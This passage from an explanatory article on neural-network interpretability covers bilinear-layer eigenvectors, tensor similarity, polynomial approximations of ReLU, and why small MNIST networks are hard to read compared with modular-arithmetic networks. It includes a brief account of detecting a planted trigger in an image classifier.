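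To check that the eigenvectors matter to the network's behaviour, Pearce and colleagues used them to design a mask, a fixed pattern added to any image to push the answer towards a chosen digit. They calculated the mask from the weights, without running the network on any images. Masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the wrong answers shifted towards 3. For a network trained without noise, the mask still worked when they restricted it to edge pixels that have ink in under 1 percent of images. This is better evidence than how the eigenvectors look as pictures, because it tests a prediction about inputs unlike any in the training data.

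### Casper's rule again

Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on the labelling rule from Casper's challenge, where the right answer is known. They subtracted the output for "false" from the output for "true" and decomposed the difference. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The matching eigenvector showed Casper's hidden 1 in its positive region and the area around the 1 in its negative region. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit chance features of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as noise and weight decay).

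A bilinear layer is almost ideally suited to this rule. In the formula that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, an image gets label 0 if its score *s* falls within a certain band. The middle of that band is −12,533.5 and half its width is 4,771.5, so the image gets label 1 if

(*s* + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5².

This is a squared match with one picture, shifted by a constant and compared with a threshold. A single eigenvector can express it if the layer has biases, which can be included by adding an input that always equals 1. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their networks but found that they helped greatly on this task. A ReLU layer doesn't compute squares, so it needs separate neurons for the two ends of the range, which is consistent with the two groups of detectors in Casper's original network.

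The method doesn't work on the original network's architecture, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule and examined that instead. They interpreted it without using the images or the hint, which is an improvement on the earlier solution. But they already knew what the answer should look like. Someone who had only the original network would first have to train a bilinear network to imitate it, and their findings about the imitation might not hold for the original.

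### Eigenvectors that mix patterns

An eigenvector can be as polysemantic as a neuron. In the workshop paper's network, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancelled this effect, so the network did not classify them as 1s. Another eigenvector for 1 combined strokes at different slants, one in its positive region and one in its negative region. Squaring makes the result positive when an image matches either region.

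The eigenvectors of a digit must also be perpendicular to each other, and the patterns in handwriting generally aren't. Two positions of the same stroke share pixels, so they usually can't both be eigenvectors, and the decomposition must express them as mixtures. Pearce and colleagues expect this to get worse with sparser data. If every digit in MNIST occupied only one quarter of the image, they would expect single eigenvectors to contain unrelated features for all four quarters. This is close to what the theory of superposition predicts for neurons, and Pearce and colleagues suggest combining eigenvectors with a method such as a sparse autoencoder.

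There is a theoretical argument for why training might nevertheless keep the parts of a bilinear layer separate. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, consider a layer that learns to match a target matrix made of perpendicular components. If *c* is the learned strength of one component and *s* its correct strength, then under their assumptions

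d*c*/d*t* = −(*a*² + *b*²)(*c* − *s*),

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two weight tables already represent that component. No other component appears in the equation, so each one grows without disturbing the rest. However, the derivation assumes that the learned matrix is already aligned with the target's components, and that those components are perpendicular. This is reasonable for the arithmetic and rotation tasks that Nema and colleagues tested. For overlapping pen strokes it is much less so.

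The change of design also lowers accuracy, though only slightly on digits. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, trained two-layer networks that all multiply two weighted sums but differ in what they do to one of the sums first. The bilinear version, which leaves that sum unchanged, reached 97.8 percent accuracy on MNIST, within about a tenth of a point of the common alternatives. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 84.6 percent, while the best alternative reached 86.8. The disadvantage seems modest in language models too. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026) reports that models of 500 million parameters needed about 4 percent more training data.

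As a compromise, Abohwo and Mosen proposed applying an only slightly nonlinear function to one of the sums. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and the most important eigenvectors stayed very similar to those of a bilinear network. But the layer no longer computes an exact quadratic formula, so its eigenvectors only approximate what it computes and are no longer guaranteed to be faithful.

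### More than one layer

Everything so far concerns a single bilinear layer. With two layers, the output is a quadratic function of quadratic functions, so it contains products of four pixel values. With *L* layers, it contains products of up to 2ᴸ pixel values.

Pearce and colleagues extended their method to multiple layers by working backwards. They decomposed the last layer for each digit, then treated every resulting eigenvector as an output of the layer before and decomposed that in turn. For a network with *L* layers of width *d*, this produces a tree with *d*ᴸ eigenvectors at the bottom for each digit. At a width of 300, that means 90,000 for two layers and 27 million for three.

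A two-layer MNIST network could still be interpreted, because each digit typically had just one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the last layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch contained sharp lines specific to a 6, while the negative branch contained vague shapes resembling one. Pearce and colleagues suspect that this helps the network reject digits that look like a 6. A sloppy 0 might match the vague shapes, which count against 6, without matching the sharp lines, which count in favour. They didn't test this by intervening on the network.

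*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm that avoids the tree. It chooses new directions for each layer, ranked by how much they matter to the whole network, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The paper tests it on a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number digits from street photographs. SVHN is much harder than MNIST, and a network with no hidden layer gets only 23 percent right. The bilinear network got 85.4 percent, about two points less than a comparable ReLU network.

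About 70 percent of the directions could be removed without reducing accuracy. Analyzing one layer at a time would have missed this. By one measure of how many directions a layer effectively uses, the whole-network method gave 2 to 13 per layer, while a standard decomposition of each layer separately gave 83 to 229.

The first two layers also did surprisingly little multiplying of one input by another. Roughly 90 percent of their interactions, measured by the size of the weights, were with the constant input, which makes those interactions linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the earlier layers were linear, and they obtained clear pictures of digits. Their three-layer network was easy to interpret partly because it behaved much like a one-layer network. The researchers expect deeper models with more complicated interactions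 between layers to be harder to interpret.

### Checking whether two networks compute the same thing

A decomposition is only useful if one can tell whether it matches the network. The usual check compares outputs on a set of images, but can miss behavior that those images don't trigger. Comparing weights directly doesn't work either, since different weights can compute the same function. In the two-pixel example, the output would still be *x*₁*x*₂ if the weight on the first pixel were doubled and the weight on the second halved, or if the neuron's two weighted sums were swapped.

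All of these versions have the same symmetric matrix *Q*, however. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use this fact to define a measure called tensor similarity. For one output of a single layer without biases, let *Q* and *R* be the symmetric matrices of the two networks. Their overlap is

⟨*Q*, *R*⟩ = 2 Σ *Q*ᵢⱼ*R*ᵢⱼ + (Σ *Q*ᵢᵢ)(Σ *R*ᵢᵢ),

and dividing it by √(⟨*Q*, *Q*⟩⟨*R*, *R*⟩) gives a number between −1 and 1. The overlap is the average product of the two outputs over all possible inputs of pure random noise, calculated without generating any. The similarity equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. For deeper networks the calculation proceeds layer by layer and never writes out the enormous full table.

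Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN. To plant a hidden trigger, they stamped a small black diamond on a tenth of the images, relabelled those images as 9, and continued training. The trigger worked 96 percent of the time but could not be detected from accuracy on clean images. They then compared copies of the network saved before and after the change. Their score was the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average similarity between copies from different periods, so a higher score means a more visible change.

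| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and showed which digit it affected. In another test, the researchers trained a network on all ten digits, removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back. The measure for the output 9 clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without.

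Both tests compare a network before and after a known change, so an investigator who has only the tampered network has nothing to compare it with. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is more thorough for detecting changes than for identifying the components responsible. The measure also works only on networks built entirely from multiplications and weighted sums, which rules out nearly all networks in use.

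### Approximating ordinary layers by polynomials

The same algebra would be more useful if it could be applied to networks that already exist. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different orders but didn't publish the results, according to a comment on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) shows how to find the best linear or quadratic approximation of a layer with ReLU or a similar function.

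ReLU is easier to approximate than its sharp corner suggests. Suppose that a neuron's total *z* varies over the images according to a standard bell curve. The best quadratic substitute for ReLU is then roughly

0.2 + 0.5*z* + 0.2*z*².

The formula correctly gives 2.0 at *z* = 2 and 0.0 at *z* = −2. It is off by 0.2 at the corner and is very inaccurate far from the centre. At *z* = −4, for example, it gives 1.4 instead of 0. But such values are rare, and the formula accounts for about 97 percent of the variation in the neuron's output, compared with 73 percent for the best straight line.

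Belrose and Rigg's formulas do this for a whole layer at once, on the assumption that the inputs follow a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian) or a mixture of several. With a single Gaussian, the best linear approximation removes the ReLU from every hidden neuron and multiplies the neuron's contribution by the probability that the neuron is on.

A quadratic approximation of an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, accounted for over 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. This makes it possible to compute eigenvectors for this network too, and they show recognisable digits. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the fit of a linear approximation got much worse, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. Apparently the network first learned what it could from single pixels and then began to use pairs of pixels.

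They also tested whether the approximation captures what the network relies on. They used the linear version to calculate ten directions in image space, then removed those directions from every test image. Removing four of them, out of 784 dimensions, brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50 percent, and removing all ten reduced it to chance, although people could still easily recognise the digits. The approximations' accuracy dropped in step with the network's.

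These results depend on MNIST in two ways. First, a mixture of Gaussians, one per digit, imitates MNIST so well that people have trouble telling the samples from real digits, and Belrose and Rigg measured the 95 percent on such samples. A mixture of Gaussians probably wouldn't imitate photographs as well. Second, the images are tiny, yet a quadratic formula for their 784 pixels still has 307,720 coefficients for pairs of pixels. The exact solution required too much computation, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler one and improved it by training. Using higher powers is infeasible for layers of realistic width, so the method is of little use on its own if a quadratic doesn't fit.

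Accounting for most of the variation in a network's outputs also doesn't guarantee that an approximation will classify every image the same way. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) studies a related problem from cryptography, where quadratics are useful because computers can evaluate them on encrypted data. The problem is when the same quadratic can replace every ReLU in a trained network, without retraining, and preserve every decision on a chosen set of images. For two classes there is an exact geometric condition, and many practical sets of images fail it. Belrose and Rigg's approximation is more flexible, since it can be any quadratic function of the pixels. But it can still disagree with the network on borderline images, which contribute little to the total variation and are often the ones for which an explanation would be most useful.

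## Why can a tiny MNIST network be harder to read than a tiny arithmetic network?

Chris Olah considers an MNIST network with one hidden layer harder to understand than image networks many times its size. Olah ranked these networks informally in a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* An MNIST network with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is "very hard". Large convolutional networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 are perhaps slightly easier, because some of their filters look clean. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, is noticeably easier because people can interpret quite a few of its neurons. InceptionV1 seems easier still.

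Olah warned that these observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. They also don't isolate a cause, because moving up the ranking changes the data from digits to photographs, changes the architecture from fully connected to convolutional, and adds layers. Size can't explain the last step, since AlexNet has roughly ten times as many parameters as InceptionV1.

The same post quotes Neel Nanda, who found one-layer transformer language models easier to interpret than large ones and therefore doubted that Olah's ranking held outside vision. So small size alone doesn't explain why small image networks are hard to understand.

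### The valley of confused abstractions

Olah's ranking fits a diagram that Olah drew for a talk in about 2017, which plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. As evhub explained it in 2019, the curve starts high because very simple models, such as linear regression, have coefficients that anyone can read. It then falls into a valley, where models are too complicated to read directly but too weak to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused concepts that only partly match the real ones. Stronger models have clearer concepts, so the curve rises until about human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah expected it to fall again as models use concepts that are still crisp but unfamiliar to people.

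Olah later asked people not to take the diagram too seriously and described it as a vague idea that might not be true.

In a review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan questioned the evidence for the rising part of the curve, which was that stronger image classifiers seem to use concepts closer to human ones. He thought it was hard to be confident about that without knowing how the network builds the concepts. When researchers search a wide enough range of images for the one that most activates a neuron, they get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything, which suggests they don't know what the neuron represents.

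Filan also pointed out that a network could use concepts that people easily understand and still be hard to interpret. People easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover those concepts in detail from the wiring of a brain.

These objections mostly concern the top of Olah's ranking. InceptionV1 may be less well understood than it looks, and studies with human participants have since examined whether larger vision models have more interpretable features. The objections don't make the single-hidden-layer MNIST network easier to understand, but they show that the ranking is mainly about whether people can describe individual neurons. If the standard were a description that could replace the network, a small network might well rank higher because there is less to replace.

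### Are small networks too weak to form good concepts?

Olah listed several possible explanations for the pattern and suspected that some combination of them was right. The original explanation, which the diagram was based on, is that weak models can't express the true concepts, so they use a mixture of poor rules that is much more complicated than the right answer and harder to reason about.

A fully connected digit classifier has no convolution, so it would need a separate stroke detector for each position. Combining pieces of several strokes into one large template may classify the digits correctly with less capacity, which would plausibly make the network harder to read.

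But weakness can't be the whole explanation. Pearce and colleagues' bilinear networks became much easier to interpret when the researchers added noise and weight decay during training, even though accuracy stayed about the same and the networks had no more neurons. The networks overfitted less, and overfitting is the next explanation on Olah's list.

### Memorised images and superposition

Overfitting might be worse on MNIST because the task is so easy. Once a network can classify nearly all the training images, it has capacity left over to fit the quirks of individual images. Olah suggested that networks trained on ImageNet might overfit less because the task is harder.

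The 512-neuron digit classifier has about seven parameters per training image, and InceptionV1 has about five. The networks differ more in how many parameters their tasks need, since even a network with no hidden layer gets most digits right. There is also some evidence from the video game CoinRun, where an experiment linked overfitting to less interpretable features.

Superposition may be how overfitting makes a network hard to read. A feature that detects one training image is almost never active, so it is well suited to superposition. In a digit network, strokes are common enough to get clean directions, but many rare, memorised features could overlap with them and make the neurons hard to interpret.

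Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied this at Anthropic with a toy network. Each artificial example had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were active at a time. The researchers scaled every example to the same length. The network had to squeeze the example *x* into just two numbers and then reconstruct it:

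*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Because *h* has only two numbers, one can plot everything the network stores on a plane. When the training set was small, the plotted features were scattered messily, but the training examples formed a regular polygon. The network had given each example its own direction and had learned little about the features. When the training set was large, five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other 9,995. At training set sizes in between, neither plot was tidy, and the error on new examples rose before falling again, which is known as double descent.

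Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, described a replication in the comments published with the paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Jermyn saw the same three stages, though the change to general features came at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Jermyn also varied how often features occur and found that networks learned a feature once it appeared roughly ten times in the data. Changing the weight decay didn't affect this threshold.

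Jermyn also included one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example in place of one of the five general features and kept the other four. A network can therefore contain both general features and memorised examples, and a memorised example looks like another feature to anyone who doesn't know which direction is which.

All of this happened in toy networks, so Olah ran a preliminary test on an MNIST classifier with 512 hidden neurons. Researchers usually can't list a real network's features, but they do know its training images. Olah measured how far each image stands out inside the network. If *h*ᵢ is the list of hidden-neuron outputs for image *i*, the measure is

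*D*ᵢ = the largest possible value, over all directions *v*, of (*v* · *h*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ(*v* · *h*ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all training images. An image scores 1 if some direction responds to it and to no other image. If 1,000 images produce identical outputs, none of them can score above 1/1,000.

Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah suggested that the network might have memorised them and treated them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

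Marius Hobbhahn, one of the solvers of Casper's challenge, replicated the result with small deviations and tested the measure further. Reassuringly, networks trained from different random starting weights ranked the images in similar orders, with rank correlations above 0.87 (1 would mean identical orders). Other findings raised doubts about the measure. Hobbhahn expected misclassified training images to score low, but their scores were spread almost evenly across the scale. Weight decay, which should discourage memorisation, had almost no effect. The pattern of scores also changed very little between a network's random starting weights and the end of training.

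That last finding seriously weakens the memorisation reading. An untrained network hasn't memorised anything, so if it gives similar scores, the measure must largely be picking out images that are unusual in themselves. The toy experiments show that networks can store memorised examples in superposition, but the MNIST test doesn't yet show that this is why digit classifiers are hard to understand.

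### Mixed neurons without a shortage of neurons

Superposition could also make small networks hard to interpret, even without overfitting. Olah noted that larger models sometimes store fewer features in superposition, which might fully explain the ranking. Olah thought superposition was the main difficulty in interpreting language models, because their features tend to be much sparser than those of vision models.

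A network can mix features even when it has enough neurons to keep them separate. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small network with 16 neurons in its first layer that had to compute only eight logical clauses, so each clause could have had its own neuron. Training instead produced overlapping groups of neurons, with individual neurons responding to several features. The usual explanation for mixing, that a network has too few neurons, doesn't fit this case. The proposed reason is that there are many more ways to encode the clauses with overlap than without, so training is more likely to find an encoding with overlap. By the same reasoning, giving a digit classifier more neurons than it needs wouldn't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one feature.

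*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures a network's compression with a sparse autoencoder, which estimates how many neurons the network would need to store its features without interference. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks needed about as many neurons as they had, so they contained very little superposition. That fits Nanda's impression that tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret. Dropout systematically reduced the number of features. But a simple dataset doesn't always lead to few features. Under adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist deliberately altered inputs, the number could rise if the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, and it fell if the task was complex or capacity was limited.

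### The network that adds on a circle

The best-known small network that people have interpreted is a transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how it does this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one layer with 512 neurons, the same number as the digit classifier, but its roughly 227,000 parameters are only a little over half as many. It receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 is next to 6.

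Training taught the network to place the numbers around a circle. For a chosen frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then adds the two angles using a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

and the matching rule for the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum. Starting again after 112 takes no extra work, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

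A single frequency would leave some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. At *k* = 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer off by eight scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by eight would score only about 1.4.

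The products of sines and cosines come mainly from the ReLU neurons. A quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85 percent of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. These neurons approximate the kind of formula that a bilinear layer computes exactly.

To test the explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas. Accuracy stayed the same, and the loss, which measures errors during training, rose by 3 percent. When they kept only the parts of the formulas that the trigonometric method requires, the loss fell by 77 percent, so the parts they removed had been slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is close to the drop-in replacement that Goh described in 2019, and no explanation of an ordinary ten-digit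 classifier comes nearly as close.

### How training cleaned up the arithmetic network

The adding network wasn't this tidy at first. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, which it initially memorised. Until about the 1,400th pass through the data, it didn't use the frequencies it later relied on. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it built up the trigonometric method but still got new pairs wrong. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In these experiments, it occurred only with weight decay or another form of regularisation.

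This is useful evidence for the overfitting explanation because only the amount of training changed, while the network's size, design and data stayed the same. With more training, the network went from memorising answers to using a short formula. The memorising stage had none of the final method's structure, but Nanda and colleagues didn't try to decipher that stage in its own terms, so it may have had some other structure.

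The same training method may not make a digit network as easy to read. A rule for addition gives the right answer for every pair of numbers and needs smaller weights than memorising the answers, so weight decay favours it. Handwritten digits have no such rule, so if someone's 4 looks like a 9, the network may have to memorise it to get the training label right.

### Do discrete inputs make the difference?

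In the discussion of Olah's ranking, another commenter, who had found a tiny modular addition network "very clean and interpretable", suggested a different reason. Discrete inputs, such as separate symbols for numbers, might suit clean, logical algorithms. An image network has to use many of its parameters to turn continuous pixel values into meaningful features, which could be what makes it confusing. The commenter was unsure of this explanation, adding "maybe I'm just overfitting."

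Casper's two challenges are a small test of this idea, and they don't support it. With a hint, the solvers recovered the rule from the network that received images. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* argues that the transformer, which received whole numbers, had never learned its rule, so discrete inputs evidently don't guarantee a clean algorithm.

Casper's image network suggests that the tasks also differ in whether their answers follow a rule that can be stated in one sentence. The labels for that network did, and so do the answers in modular addition, but no one-sentence rule for recognizing a 5 could be applied to pixels.

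A network is also easier to read when people already know the right terms for describing it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that transformers that multiply modulo a prime number looked hard to interpret because earlier researchers analyzed them using the kind of frequencies that suit addition. In that analysis, the transformers used all frequencies at once, which suggested that multiplication relied on a different and less interpretable method than addition.

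For any prime number, all the nonzero remainders are powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves when divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. Arranging the numbers by their exponents shows that the multiplying network again uses only a few frequencies, that its neurons fall into clean groups, and that it multiplies by adding exponents.

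A digit classifier could be hard to read for a similar reason. Number theory had the right terms for describing multiplication long before anyone trained a network to do it. Nobody has an equivalent theory of handwriting, so researchers mostly look for strokes and loops, which the network may not use. Pearce and colleagues' eigenvectors are one attempt at better terms, and they reveal structure in some digit networks that is hard to see in individual neurons.

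### Tiny networks that resist explanation

A network can be hard to read even if it is tiny and its task can be described in one sentence. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. It focuses on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each one.

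| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ReLU divides the inputs into a few regions, and within each region the network computes a weighted sum. ARC checked the regions one by one and calculated from the weights that the network should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. For the 32-parameter network, ARC also had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In larger networks, the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking them all is infeasible.

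ARC therefore looked for features in the 432-parameter network. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one. Another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Two more track the maximum with one earlier number left out, minus the latest number. These features make sense because leaving out the largest number in a sequence makes the second largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the trained network's neurons don't correspond to neurons in the hand-built one. ARC could describe 5 of the 16 in this way, and most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate.

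The hand-built network uses 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has only 16. This seems to fit Olah's original explanation that a network without room for the right concepts uses a mixture of rougher ones. ARC didn't show that 22 is the minimum, so a clean solution with 16 neurons could still exist. But the trained network is also less accurate, as one would expect if it had too few neurons.

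ARC's idea of understanding is much stricter than Olah's. ARC treats an explanation as a way of estimating a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. A full understanding must also not rely on more coincidences than training could have put there, which ARC measures in bits. Checking whether a number is positive or negative counts as one bit, and finding that two coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 counts as about 11. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses around 40 bits in total, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of selection that training did. For the 432-parameter network, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate the accuracy from the weights as efficiently as testing random examples does.

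By looser standards, people do understand part of this network. But it is still evidence against the assumption that a small network is easy to explain completely, since it has nearly a thousand times fewer parameters than the 512-neuron digit classifier and a far simpler task. Because its inputs are real numbers instead of discrete symbols, it isn't evidence against the idea that discrete inputs help.

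### Facts about the data that can't be summarised

A digit classifier may have no short explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people understand something only if they can describe it compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define and train a network that recognises objects, and people understand that code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and most of the information in them comes from the data.

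Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to never lose. No one has found a short list of rules for playing Go that well. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve play considerably. They think recognising objects is like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that uses such facts has to store them, and a description that leaves them out won't work as well as the network.

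They extend the argument to MNIST, writing that even the "somewhat trivial" networks that solve it can't readily be compressed into a readable form. They cite only a 2017 paper by Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton about training a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A poor result with decision trees wouldn't rule out better formats.

Later results from Pearce and colleagues suggest that a few patterns per digit can account for most of the accuracy. Their bilinear networks lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy when reduced to ten eigenvectors per digit. That makes 100 pictures, which a person can look through in a few minutes.

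The remainder isn't negligible, though. Losing a point of accuracy would add 100 mistakes to the about 200 that a network with 98 percent accuracy already makes on the test images. The 100 pictures, at 784 pixels each, still contain 78,400 numbers, while five frequencies and a trigonometric formula describe nearly everything the adding network does. Much of this difference must come from the data, because one rule generates all 12,769 sums, while hundreds of people wrote the digits, each in their own way.

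Incompressible data can explain why digits are harder than addition, but not why Olah found InceptionV1 easier to understand than MNIST networks. InceptionV1 was trained on photographs in 1,000 classes, which contain far more facts that resist summary than handwritten digits do. By Lillicrap and Kording's argument, it should therefore be harder to understand than any MNIST network. They note that researchers can't readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions aren't understandable. Olah and Lillicrap and Kording could both be right if they mean different things by understanding. A person may find it easier to say what a neuron detects in InceptionV1 than in an MNIST network, even though a complete account of InceptionV1 would be much longer.

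## Does simpler training data produce less interpretable features?

Photographs contain more information than digits, so a complete account of a photograph classifier has to be longer. Its individual features could still be easier to describe if varied data lead a network to learn features that people recognise. Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed this in 2020, after studying a network that plays a video game. Chris Olah guided that project, so the proposal isn't independent support for his opinion that small MNIST networks are unusually hard to read.

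### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops interpretable features at some level of abstraction if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do. Colours and edges would be at a low level, whole objects at a higher one, and interactions between objects at a higher one still.

Hilton and colleagues argue for the "only if" part by appealing to overfitting. They expect people to understand a feature only if it is general enough. When the data vary too little, training does not favour general features, because memorising the examples works just as well.

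They mean the "if" part less strictly. Diversity can't guarantee an interpretable feature, since the feature must also be useful for the task. Cloud features wouldn't help a network count cars, however varied the skies in its training photographs. But they think diversity does lead to interpretable features very often in practice, because a lack of diversity usually limits generalisation.

The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands because it comes with no way to measure whether data are diverse enough. If a network is uninterpretable, one can always say its data lacked diversity at the relevant level. Hilton and colleagues listed defining these terms precisely as an open question and called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

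### A game with 100 levels or 100,000

The game is CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game builds each level at random, so an experimenter can choose how many different levels a network trains on.

The network takes one 64-by-64-pixel colour frame at a time. It chooses among nine actions and estimates how likely the character is to succeed (the value estimate). Its five convolutional and three fully connected layers have about 360,000 parameters in total, slightly fewer than the 512-neuron digit classifier. If this network has readable features, small size alone doesn't make image networks unreadable.

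To find features, Hilton and colleagues calculated how much each neuron in the third convolutional layer raised or lowered the value estimate at each place on the screen. They then condensed these contributions into eight features by grouping those that tended to occur together. Most of the features corresponded closely to a single neuron. In the well-trained network, the features included detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

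The experiment kept the architecture fixed and varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000, with two training runs each. Two researchers scored the eight features of every network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects, and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. Background objects, for example, shouldn't change the estimate.

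| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features rated interpretable, average | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99 percent of the levels they had trained on, so the difference between them is in what they learned. The value estimate of a network trained on 100 levels rose smoothly as the character advanced. The network had apparently memorised how long each level takes, and it used irrelevant background objects to locate the character.

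The scores are rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 53 percent of the features interpretable and the other 9 percent. The blinding was also imperfect, because a smooth value estimate reveals that a network has memorised its levels. The two researchers stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. Hilton and colleagues therefore call the results "primarily illustrative". Still, the trend is large enough to hold despite a good deal of error and bias. Every rating at 10,000 levels or more is higher than every rating at 3,000 or fewer, though only narrowly in the closest case.

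Interpretability and generalisation didn't improve at the same pace. Going from 100 to 1,000 training levels raised success on unseen levels by 11 points but made the features no easier to read. Most of the improvement in the features came after the network could already complete 90 percent of unseen levels. Henighan and colleagues trained toy networks on datasets of different sizes and found a messy stage between storing examples and storing features. Something similar may have happened here, but four ratings per row are too few to tell.

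Hilton and colleagues also checked that the features affect how the network plays. They edited the weights of a well-trained network to remove the buzzsaw feature, and the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while losses to enemies hardly changed. But when they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it lost 32 percent of levels to them. The label "buzzsaw detector" was therefore correct, but the edited network must still have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws.

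### Only what varied was readable

Even with 100,000 levels, Hilton and colleagues could interpret the features of one layer much more easily than those of the others. That layer locates objects, and the arrangement of objects is what CoinRun randomises.

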